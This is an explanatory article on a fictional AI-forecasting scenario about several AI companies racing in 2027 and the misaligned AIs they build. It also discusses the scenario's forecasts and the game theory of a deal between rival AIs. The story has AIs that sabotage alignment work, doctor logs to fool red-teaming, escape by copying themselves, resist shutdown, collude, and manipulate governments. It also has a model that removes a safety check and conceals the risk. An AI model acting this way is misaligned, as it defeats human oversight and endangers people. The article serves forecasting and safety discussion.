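# "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?": Steven Veld's alternative to AI 2027

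## What is this scenario, and what does it change from AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a fictional account, about 6,000 words long, of a race between several AI companies in 2027 and the struggle for power among the AI systems they build. Steven Veld wrote it at the start of 2026. It reworks the project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast from April 2025 in which AI overtakes human experts within about a year. Veld changed two of that forecast's main assumptions and a few smaller ones, then worked out how events might unfold.

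The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that also runs tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI crisis. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. Veld was a fellow of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a twelve-week programme in Berkeley that pairs new researchers with mentors. He is the only author on the MATS listing, Veld (2026), though the text uses "we". Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group, had a large part in choosing the events, and according to Veld they "broadly agree that the events are at least plausible".

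### AI 2027 up to the branching point

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group wrote the original forecast because it knew of no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. The team wrote one period at a time, each following from the last, until they had an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group invited others to write rival scenarios, and Veld's is one of these, though it came from within the group.

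The leading company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by about six months in 2026.

OpenBrain's AIs are large neural networks. Training one means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called its weights, until it performs its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the AI. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in under two hours. They take about 4% of the roughly three-terabyte file from each of some 25 servers. But China is short of compute, the computing power needed to train and run AIs. By August 2027 it has 10% of the world's supply, while OpenBrain alone has 20%.

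OpenBrain focuses on AIs that can do AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project tracks this with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI help achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Forecasters call this period of rapidly accelerating progress the takeoff. The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from growth in compute, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

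One of the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, in March 2027, is "neuralese". An ordinary language model works through a hard problem by writing text to itself in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number inside the network. The network's internal signals consist of thousands of such numbers. A model using neuralese feeds those signals directly back into itself, which lets it pass along perhaps 1,000 times as much information per step, but people can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it. The use of neuralese is a guess, and the AI Futures Project concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, their misalignment would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more optimistic.

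An AI is misaligned when its goals are not the ones its developers intended. OpenBrain sets out the intended goals and rules in a document called the Spec and trains its models to follow it, but cannot check whether the training worked. Outside a few fields where answers are easy to verify, training rewards claims that appear honest, whether or not they are. Agent-3 ends up misaligned in that it flatters people and covers up failures, but it doesn't plot against the company. Agent-4, which appears in September 2027 and is better than any human at AI research, is *adversarially* misaligned. It knows that its long-term goals conflict with OpenBrain's, and it secretly works against the company. It plans to build a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and only appears to follow the Spec.

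OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, sometimes in copies working on unrelated tasks. The researchers circulate a memo about the evidence, which is not proof because the probes give false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry. With DeepCent only two months behind, a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. At this point AI 2027 splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

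### What Veld changed

Veld keeps much of this. Agent-4 still appears in September, and the memo still leaks in October. But OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are both only one month behind going into 2027. Veld added them because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and he thought it reasonable to assume they still would be in 2027.

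A one-month lead represents more progress in September than in January because AI is speeding up research more by then. A month equals about three months of ordinary algorithmic research at a multiplier of 3, and about four years at a multiplier of 50. Rivals that are close at the start of a takeoff may not stay close, and in the story OpenBrain begins to pull away by the summer.

Veld expects a tighter race to put more pressure on each company not to slow down, to make companies release powerful models to the public earlier (since they need revenue and investors), and to produce a wider variety of AIs, some of which may turn out better aligned than others. He gives the added pressure little weight in the plot because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027, leaving little for extra competition to cut.

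The other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. AI 2027 explains that Agent-4 doesn't try to escape before the memo because it will get to design the next model as long as OpenBrain trusts it. That reason no longer applies once OpenBrain has found it out, yet in the slowdown ending OpenBrain shuts it down without a struggle. In comments published alongside Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo admits that this was a flaw and that a real Agent-4 would probably find some way to fight. Veld's Agent-4 foresees its likely exposure and prepares for it, first by letting Chinese hackers steal its weights. This idea builds on AI 2027, where American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might ally itself with a foreign power for protection.

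Veld also lists three "more minor" differences:

- Alignment is slightly easier.
- The US government reacts somewhat more competently.
- AI's powers of persuasion and manipulation play a larger role.

These changes affect the plot more than the word "minor" suggests. Much of the story depends on Elaris Labs ending up with a mostly aligned AI, Elara-3. Having more companies in the race makes it more likely that one of them succeeds, but Veld grants that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project team. One reader on the AI Futures Project blog doubted that Elara-3 would be so aligned. Another thought that neither the public nor Washington would care until too late, and Veld replied that he also gave this view a lot of probability. When a reader asked why suspicious governments would sign the treaty near the end of the story, Veld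 answered partly that the AIs are superhuman at persuasion and all want the treaty signed.

Veld calls the two main changes, close rivals and a defiant Agent-4, "independent variables" and attributes most of the divergence from AI 2027 to them. But the scenario changes five things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the outcome comes from those two and how much from an easier alignment problem. A version with the two main changes and AI 2027's gloomier view of alignment might end quite differently.

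### Why the story still happens in 2027

Veld kept the date because changing it too would have made the comparison even harder. 2027 was the team's *modal* year, the one they thought most likely, rather than their median, the date they thought as likely to be too early as too late. The mode can be earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail, because 2027 can be more likely than any other year while most of the probability still lies after it.

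The gap between the scenario's dates and the team's forecasts was there from the beginning. Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027 for readability, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on it, and that other members had later dates. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". By the time Veld was writing, the gap had widened. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. So at the start of 2026, Kokotajlo, the group's director, put the automated coder about two years later than Veld's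 story puts Agent-4, a much more capable AI.

Veld argues that many of the same dynamics would play out in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how fast takeoff is than on when it begins. This seems right, since the plot requires Agent-4 to go from new model to world power in about three months while governments improvise. If AI research sped up threefold and then got no faster, a one-month lead would matter very little, and the US and China would have years to develop ways of checking each other's datacenters.

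The date has since become much less embarrassing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found quantitative measures of progress moving at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Then the independent evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of AI 2027.

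In the update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The update's simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate of the present pace, gives a median of February 2027. But Lifland and colleagues report that the same model had given the present pace less than a 4% chance even on its most aggressive settings, and they have not settled why it was wrong.

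Others changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, but not about whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly excel at everything else. Other fields might need data that is slow to collect. Veld's Agent-4 has to be far better than human experts in several fields, including hacking and biology, to threaten anyone. If Tadepalli is right, the fast takeoff that Veld says his story depends on is less likely, whatever year it is supposed to start.

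### What kind of claim it is

Veld describes the events as his own view of what is most likely to happen. In reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, he agreed that things are unlikely to unfold exactly as he wrote them and said that most of the value lay in raising considerations. Both can be true. If each of ten successive steps has an 80% chance of going as written, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance, but it may still be more likely than any other single sequence.

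The scenario's claim to be "most likely" cannot really cover anything after the deal that the rival AIs strike in December 2027. In the story the deal holds, but Veld says in a note that it could also plausibly collapse, followed by an attempted AI takeover and world war. He finds it hard to judge which outcome is likelier, and he followed the peaceful branch in large part because it was "more tractable to model". Kokotajlo's endorsement is also qualified. He finds the pattern of rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, and thinks the US might simply have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a third world war. He still takes the pattern seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

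## What happens in the story, month by month?

### January to August 2027: four companies and a hospital accident

The story opens with OpenBrain one month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. All three sell AI agents. Elaris's Elara-1 is a very reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph's Neuro-1 leads on nearly every coding benchmark, and OpenBrain's Agent-1 is the world's best automated researcher. OpenBrain is ahead because it has also begun the last stage of training Agent-2 and is already using it for its own research.

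DeepCent is more than six months behind. The Chinese government has spies in all three American companies, so it knows what Agent-2 can do, and it orders its hackers to steal the weights. The theft succeeds, though the hackers make little effort to hide it. DeepCent trains its copy further and names it Deep-1. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the American companies' security teams and writes stricter security terms into their contracts. The companies comply, but none of them slows down, because any company that did would lose to the other two.

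The four companies get through twelve models by the end of October:

| Company | January–April | May–August | September–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Agent-1, Agent-2, Agent-3 (neuralese) | Agent-3 | Agent-4 |
| NeuroMorph | Neuro-1, Neuro-2 (neuralese) | Neuro-3 | Merges into Elaris |
| Elaris Labs | Elara-1, Elara-2 (readable text) | Elara-3 (neuralese) | Elara-3 |
| DeepCent | Deep-1 (from the stolen Agent-2) | Deep-1 | Deep-2 (Deep-1 improved with Agent-4's help) |

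OpenBrain is the first to get neuralese working, and adds it to Agent-2's written reasoning to create Agent-3. NeuroMorph soon does the same with Neuro-2. Elaris tries neuralese too, but finds that it makes "reward hacking" harder to catch. Reward hacking is when an AI earns a high score in training through a shortcut its developers didn't want. To protect its reputation for reliability, Elaris keeps Elara-2's reasoning in readable text and works on making that text more efficient.

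By May the companies are arguing internally about whether to release their best models. Some executives want more time to fix them, and would rather use scarce compute for research than for customers. Others say the companies need revenue and investment to build the next datacenters, and they win the argument. The new agents can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work. Unemployment jumps, the public turns against AI, and corporate profits soar.

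One hospital network has Neuro-2 update the software in its automated medication dispensers. To make the code faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely triggers. Without the check, the dispensers release extra doses when the system is busy, and four intensive-care patients die within weeks. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the model's logs and reasoning that it had identified the risk of an overdose, but went ahead without telling the engineers. Neuro-2 did this because its training had rewarded speed, not to hurt anyone. The training had never included the conditions that caused the overdoses, so NeuroMorph had no chance to correct this shortcut.

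Protests break out in several states and NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2. The White House sends more federal overseers to the companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill. It requires companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for national security testing. It also authorises $1.5 billion for research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and control (limiting the damage a misaligned AI could do).

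The reader on the AI Futures Project blog who expected nobody to care until too late didn't believe this part. He thought four deaths would be in the news for a day, that it might take about 10,000 to change policy, and that the change would probably be a general slowdown that didn't help alignment much. Veld replied that the deaths aren't the only cause, since by then people are losing their jobs and have seen near-frontier AI in use. He added that the most drastic measures in the story come from the executive branch, which gets its information from the military and the intelligence agencies. That is a fair defence of the President's actions in the autumn, but a weaker one of the bill, which needs votes in Congress. Veld thinks existing coalitions with groups worried about jobs, copyright and child safety could supply those votes.

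The accident also prompts changes at NeuroMorph. Its safety team finds that a recent fall in reward hacking was largely an illusion, because the model had become subtler about it. The company raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. It has most success with deception probes, which take little enough compute to use while the model runs. After more alignment training, NeuroMorph starts using a new model, Neuro-3, inside the company. It can't rule out that Neuro-3 has just become better at hiding its misalignment, but OpenBrain is increasing its lead and NeuroMorph believes it has no time to check. The heads of NeuroMorph and Elaris start private talks about a merger.

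Elaris is also falling behind. It has more compute than its rivals, but reasoning in text wastes too much of it. Using NeuroMorph's interpretability research, Elaris trains Elara-3, a neuralese model that doesn't show the bad behaviour Elaris saw in the spring. Elara-3 is the only leading AI in the story that turns out to be on the humans' side. It might not exist if the hospital deaths hadn't frightened NeuroMorph into spending more on safety.

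This is one of the less developed parts of the plot. NeuroMorph had the same research and was still unsure about Neuro-3, while Elaris is simply satisfied with its results. Veld explains this in his commentary on the AI Futures Project blog by arguing that honesty tends to carry over from one model to the next. Elara-2 tells its developers the truth about its own behaviour, so they notice when its alignment starts to drift and can correct it before building Elara-3. He calls this feedback loop brittle because other goals that emerge in training can outweigh honesty.

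### September and October: Agent-4 finds an ally

Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September and is good enough at prediction to see that the company may well catch it. When the safety researchers circulate their memo at the end of the month, Agent-4 puts its contingency plans into action.

Agent-4 could try to smuggle out its own weights, but it keeps that as a last resort because it would have little compute, no powerful allies and no excuse if OpenBrain caught it. Being stolen by Chinese hackers would solve all three problems. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work and Chinese attempts at theft are common, so it lets the next one succeed. OpenBrain doesn't notice, and even the hackers don't know they had help.

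Another reader asked why an AI would scheme like this, when the failures people see in real models look more like sloppiness than a private agenda. Veld doesn't show how Agent-4 acquired its goals. Elsewhere in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog, he gives the usual argument that a very powerful AI, whatever it ultimately wants, will benefit from avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and disempowering anyone who might interfere. This explains why an AI with long-term goals of its own would seek power, but not why training would produce such goals, which was the reader's question.

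At DeepCent, Deep-1 already handles security, writes the training code and chooses the experiments. The staff give it Agent-4's weights to study and tell it to watch for American tricks. But Deep-1 is misaligned too. It gets around DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4, and agrees to join forces because otherwise both would probably end up powerless next to the Americans. Soon hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs are working together throughout the company, and Agent-4's ideas about algorithms are making Deep-1 far more capable.

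On 10 October the whistleblower leaks the memo. OpenBrain, which still doesn't know about the theft, locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share, so they can't use it to communicate in secret. The leak also settles the merger talks, and Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes its president, and Elara-3 becomes its only flagship model.

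Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction, and the executive branch wants more evidence. The President orders "alignment red-teaming", in which Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for hidden goals. Nobody has evidence nearly as serious against Elara-3, but officials don't want to rely on its findings without testing it too.

### The red-teaming and the shutdown

The Department of Energy runs the tests. Both companies have to hand over their models' complete memory banks and output logs. The department then starts several copies of each AI and, to prevent collusion, cuts them off from the copies working at the companies. It gives the isolated copies the data.

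In a week, the two AIs devise and run hundreds of tests on each other that human researchers would have taken months to come up with. They try to decode each other's neuralese memories and search them for signs of misalignment. They set each other practical tasks and watch for sabotage, and they use interpretability tools to look for deliberate deception.

Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. But Agent-4 is more intelligent and has no scruples. Before the tests began, it removed the most incriminating evidence from its logs, including any trace of its part in the theft. During the tests, it draws attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's record. The results are ambiguous, and the human scientists can't tell which AI to believe.

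Isolating the copies doesn't help with this, because Agent-4 has already doctored the evidence the department gives them. Veld thinks an honest AI has an advantage here "in the limit", since false stories have inconsistencies that reality lacks. But the officials have only a week, which is far short of that limit, to judge an argument between two experts whose work they can't check.

Their one firm conclusion is that either AI, if adversarially misaligned, could probably protect its goals from further alignment training, which Veld calls "goal guarding". The US therefore can't rely on retraining Agent-4. It would have to shut it down and build a new model by different methods, at the risk of losing the race to China. But if the US wins the race with a misaligned AI, the AI is the real winner. The White House decides that it can't keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned",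 and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. Elara-3 continues under very strict controls. The decision would have been much harder if OpenBrain had been the only serious American company, because the US would have had no Elara-3 to fall back on.

The US also starts to consider a joint pause with China, and puts money into technology that could verify one.

In Beijing, experts use Deep-1 to help interpret the published results, and it nudges them towards doubt. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two and that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. DeepCent still worries about sabotage. Its own AI is now almost as capable as Agent-4, so the company renames its AI Deep-2 and freezes all its copies of Agent-4, keeping the weights in case it changes its mind. Before the freeze is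 complete, Agent-4 uses its last resort and copies itself to a handful of computing sites around the world.

### November: the contest for other governments

American intelligence discovers that DeepCent has an AI far better than Deep-1, its model from less than two months earlier, and that the US is behind for the first time. The President decides to concentrate the country's compute in one company, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Elara-3 looks more trustworthy with each round of tests, while Agent-3 shows signs of the same problem as Agent-4, so the President has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris. More than 300,000 automated researchers there work to improve Elara-3. A new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders makes the decisions that matter for national security.

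In the scenario's main text, Elaris also devotes 20% of its compute to alignment and control. In the summary and commentary of the same AI Futures Project post, Veld gives the figure as 20% of *the nation's* AI compute. These would be the same amount only if Elaris owned all the country's AI compute. Either figure is well above the 3–9% that the companies were spending in August.

Agent-4 has been shut down in both the US and China, and it sees two ways to get what it wants. It could take over the world, or make a deal with humans for a share of future resources. Having governments run it would help with both, since they could give it compute, access to infrastructure and weapons, and the attention of powerful people it could manipulate. The US and China could do without Agent-4 because they had good AIs of their own, which most countries lack.

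On 5 November Agent-4 releases its weights publicly, in so many places that the US can't remove them all. It then tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the US shut it down because it wouldn't be a tool of American power, and that within a year the US will have a superintelligence and dominate everyone else. It says they needn't trust it completely, as long as they trust the US less. It promises that they will be able to see everything it does and switch it off whenever they like. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that it can help them personally.

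The US responds with threats and offers:

- Any government that runs Agent-4 will face public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and broad trade restrictions.
- Governments that cooperate will share a "Sovereign Compute Fund" of 15% of America's AI compute. They can use the strongest version of Elara-3, well ahead of anything available to the public, and adapt it to their needs.
- In exchange, they must let American auditors inspect their large datacenters for traces of Agent-4. The US will open its own datacenters to foreign inspectors.
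- The closest allies (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel) also get seats on the Oversight Committee. They can vote on certain high-stakes decisions, such as anything that might give the US a decisive advantage in a war.

The inspections depend on a method for recognising Agent-4 by a "fingerprint" it can't easily disguise. Veld is very unsure that such a method would exist by then. Without one, inspectors would have to check everything a datacenter was running, and governments would find that much harder to accept.

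All the closest US allies and a number of other countries accept the offer. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and cautiously start to use Agent-4 for low-stakes work. They object that Elara-3 would still run on American computers and that the offer doesn't guarantee access to later models. If they run Agent-4 on their own machines, Washington can't cut them off. The red-teaming results are a reason to distrust Agent-4, but by this time many people outside the US doubt those results, partly because Agent-4 and Deep-2 have been covertly encouraging them to.

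Agent-4 makes itself indispensable by creating demand for its services. It helps hackers, terrorists and other criminals, so some governments bring it into their police and cyberdefence work. Crime then falls sharply. If anyone traces a crime back to Agent-4, it says the criminals tricked it into helping.

More countries call on the US to stop developing AI, and a few threaten to bomb its datacenters. They know that even with Agent-4 they will eventually fall behind, because the US has so much more compute. Some launch cyberattacks to slow it down. Veld told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that many of these attacks would be designed to destroy hardware, and that a longer draft of the scenario estimated they would slow AI progress by about 10%. The reader thought attacks could slow it considerably more, for example by targeting power supplies and employees. A longer delay to Elara-3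 would matter to the plot because it would give Agent-4 and Deep-2 more time, which they are short of.

As war begins to look likely, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drones and cruise missiles. Where they don't, it hacks into the military software. Deep-2 gains control of a large part of China's military technology, though neither AI can get into any country's nuclear command systems. Agent-4 also helps a few terrorist groups start making biological weapons. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and Elara-3 will soon be far ahead of them, so they decide to force a confrontation.

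### December 2027 and after

On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits a major Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack self-defence and promises more attacks until the US stops developing AI. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response.

The US has just regained a narrow lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 talks them out of it, arguing that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of what is happening and don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do, and that the US is well placed to make a deal. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there.

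This restraint makes a world war less likely, and without a war, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have little hope of taking over. They contact Elara-3 directly and propose a settlement. They care little about Earth and will leave it to Elara-3, but they want most of the rest of the universe. After bargaining, Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three AIs will also design Consensus-1, which will enforce both this bargain and a public treaty limiting AI development.

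Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments about the treaty but leave out the division of space. By the end of the year, the US, China and a few other countries with a lot of compute have signed. The official position is now that concerns about Agent-4's alignment were overblown. The US government had shut Agent-4 down two months earlier because it was probably misaligned, and the few Americans who know about the deal know those concerns were justified.

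The treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028 and at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Only 13% of the world's AI compute had been serving customers, so governments can keep some of the most useful services going, but AI companies still have to ration access and withdraw their most expensive models. The economy is in disarray, and some people fear it will collapse. There is also heavy surveillance to find hidden datacenters and laboratories. Some governments discuss leaving the treaty, but all the AIs advise them to stay in and help limit the damage. Consensus-1 starts work in the spring as datacenters gradually reopen. By December it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a "speed limit" replaces the ban on AI progress.

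In 2029 robots become part of daily life and every country introduces a universal basic income. Scientists achieve fusion power and fast space travel. Over the following decades Consensus-1 honours the secret bargain, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave Earth to remake other planets for their own purposes. Elara-3 keeps serving American goals, including the overthrow of the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments. Countries join a world government led by the US, and humans settle the quarter of space left to them. China's leaders learn too late that Deep-2 has kept its half of the universe for itself, even though its bargaining power came largely from their trust and their computers.

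## Why do the rival AIs make deals, and would the deals hold?

The AIs in Veld's story have incompatible goals, yet they divide the universe without fighting over it. They do this through two deals, Deep-1's merger with Agent-4 in October and the three-way bargain in December. In both deals, the AIs gain by cooperating but would also gain by cheating later.

### Why Deep-1 merges with Agent-4

Deep-1 doesn't need Agent-4's consent to use the stolen weights. It could try to extract Agent-4's ideas about algorithms from them, or run copies of Agent-4 as researchers. In comments on the AI Futures Project blog, Veld doubts that either would work well. Extracting ideas would be slow because Deep-1 can't make much sense of the weights. Copying large chunks of the network would be faster, but the parts that make Agent-4 capable may be hard to separate from the parts that hold its goals, so Deep-1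 could end up copying the goals too. Copies working as researchers would realise what Deep-1 was doing and "sandbag", meaning deliberately perform worse than they could.

Agent-4 also makes its offer all or nothing, which Veld sums up as "cooperate fully now, or else I won't help you at all". It can make this threat because it could still copy itself to computers elsewhere. If it were willing to give a little help for a little compute, Deep-1 would accept that deal and Agent-4 would be worse off. Deep-1 is also running out of time. The US has more compute, which matters most once AIs do the research, so Deep-1 is almost certain to lose to whichever American model beats the others.

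One reader found this too hasty. The reader argued that OpenBrain wouldn't have adopted Agent-4 unless it outperformed Agent-3 even while hiding its intentions, so Deep-1 should be able to get at least that level of performance from an unwilling Agent-4. The reader also thought that an AI so much smarter than Deep-1 would simply take over the merged group. Veld replied that DeepCent's staff decide which models run on their servers, and that they trust Deep-1 more than an American model, so Deep-1 could probably persuade them to shut Agent-4 down. But he granted that Deep-1 might get a lot out of Agent-4 without its cooperation. He also agreed that a slower, phased merger would be more rational, and said he made it abrupt partly to keep the story short.

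Agent-4's threat to walk away seems weaker than Veld suggests. Agent-4 treats escape as a last resort, so it would probably accept a trial period instead. Veld says he isn't sure how the game theory works out here, and that he would most like to expand this part of the scenario. A phased merger wouldn't have to change the plot much, as long as Agent-4 handed over its best ideas before DeepCent froze it in late October.

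The merger is also supposed to stop either AI from betraying the other. Each would prefer to cooperate only while that was useful, then turn on its partner once it could seize power alone. Veld has the merger prevent this by making the AIs depend on each other, with copies of both working together throughout DeepCent. But the freeze ends that arrangement within weeks, and by then Deep-1 has the algorithms it wanted. After that, they stay allied because neither can beat the United States alone. That reason would last while the US remained a threat, but it wouldn't protect Agent-4's share of the winnings afterwards.

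### Why Agent-4 gives its weights away

When Agent-4 publicly releases its weights in November, it gives up control over who runs it. But it has learned to protect its goals from retraining, and it can refuse or deliberately underperform if a new owner wants something that would hurt its plans. Its main targets are governments, which have most of the compute and power, and it sees little harm in companies and criminals having copies too. OpenBrain already has the weights, so the release gives the Americans nothing new to study. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog connected Agent-4's earlier plan, letting China steal it, with Kokotajlo's essay on conquistadors such as Cortés and Pizarro, and with the idea that an AI would ally with some humans instead of fighting all of them at once. In November Agent-4 tries the same approach with several dozen governments.

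Each new host gives Agent-4 a slightly better chance of taking over. It also increases the damage Agent-4 could do in a war it lost, which helps it in the bargaining.

Agent-4 has to move quickly, though. In his commentary for the AI Futures Project, Veld argues that aligned and misaligned AIs have different advantages. An aligned AI is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, although this didn't help Elara-3 much in a week of testing. It can also win human support, which matters far more in the story because it brings America's compute. Elara-3's advice then helps the US government make better decisions, while governments that listen to Agent-4 or Deep-2 make steadily worse ones.

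A misaligned AI can do harm without hesitation. In any field where attacking is easier than defending, perhaps including biology and hacking, this gives it an edge over an AI trained to be harmless. It can also act without asking permission. For example, Agent-4 can help criminals so that police forces will need its services, whereas Elara-3 would either rule this out or ask its overseers first. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over, given more time before Elara-3 overtook them. By December, Elara-3 is about to overtake them, and they decide to use their leverage while they still have it.

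### What a 10% chance of victory is worth

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both.

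More generally, suppose side A would win everything with probability *p*, and that war would do damage worth *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The figures in the rest of this calculation are illustrative, not Veld's. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a takeover at 10%, so *p* is 0.1, yet the deal gives them 75% of space. If the Americans are risk-neutral, they should accept it only if *c*<sub>B</sub> is at least 0.65, meaning that a war would be at least as bad for them as losing 65% of space.

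Veld has two explanations for the lopsided split. Elara-3 is risk-averse, like the people it represents, and would settle for a small share to avoid the chance of losing everything. It also hates the death and destruction war would bring. To see how much each explanation must account for, suppose Elara-3's side values a share *x* of space at *x*<sup>*a*</sup>. When *a* is 1, half of space is worth half as much as all of it. A smaller *a* means the size of the share matters less. If war did no harm and gave this side a 90% chance of winning all of space, it would accept 25% only if 0.25<sup>*a*</sup> ≥ 0.9, which requires *a* to be no more than about 0.076.

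| *a* | Smallest share it would accept if war cost nothing | Cost of war that would make it accept 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 66% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.03 |
| 0.076 | 25% | 0 |

An *a* of 0.076 is extreme. Someone with that value would trade a 50% chance of getting all of space for a guaranteed 0.011% of it. So risk aversion over space can't plausibly explain the deal alone, and fear of the war must also explain much of it. The 10% may also overstate Agent-4 and Deep-2's chances, because they made that estimate before the US held back from escalating against Iran, which left them less hopeful of starting a world war.

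The deal makes more sense once Earth is included. Elara-3's side keeps all of it, and the other two AIs hardly want it. Suppose a fraction *s* of everything the Americans value is in space and the rest is on Earth. The deal is then worth 1 − 0.75*s* to them, compared with 0.9 for a war they have a 90% chance of winning. They should accept if *s* is below about 0.13, even if they don't mind risk and ignore casualties. I doubt many voters would put distant galaxies above 13% of everything they care about.

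This explains why the Americans might accept 25%, but not why they couldn't get more. Veld describes Agent-4 and Deep-2 as closer to risk-neutral than most humans, and very sensitive to how much they stand to gain. On the same figures, they should prefer any share above 10% to a war. Their threat to fight is believable because they expect to become irrelevant if they wait, but they should still have taken 30% if Elara-3 had insisted. Veld says they exploit Elara-3's dislike of conflict, but he doesn't explain why it and the White House don't bargain harder.

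The two misaligned AIs split their 75% two to one. Deep-2 gets the larger share because it has more compute and the trust of China's leaders, who are much more powerful than any government hosting Agent-4.

A reader on the AI Futures Project blog thought the threat was self-defeating. To get a deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that they have terrible weapons, but they have been hiding those weapons so that nobody can prepare for them. Fearon describes a similar problem in Japan's war with Russia in 1904. Japan's forces were better than the Russians believed, but the Russians had no reason to trust Japan if it said so, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

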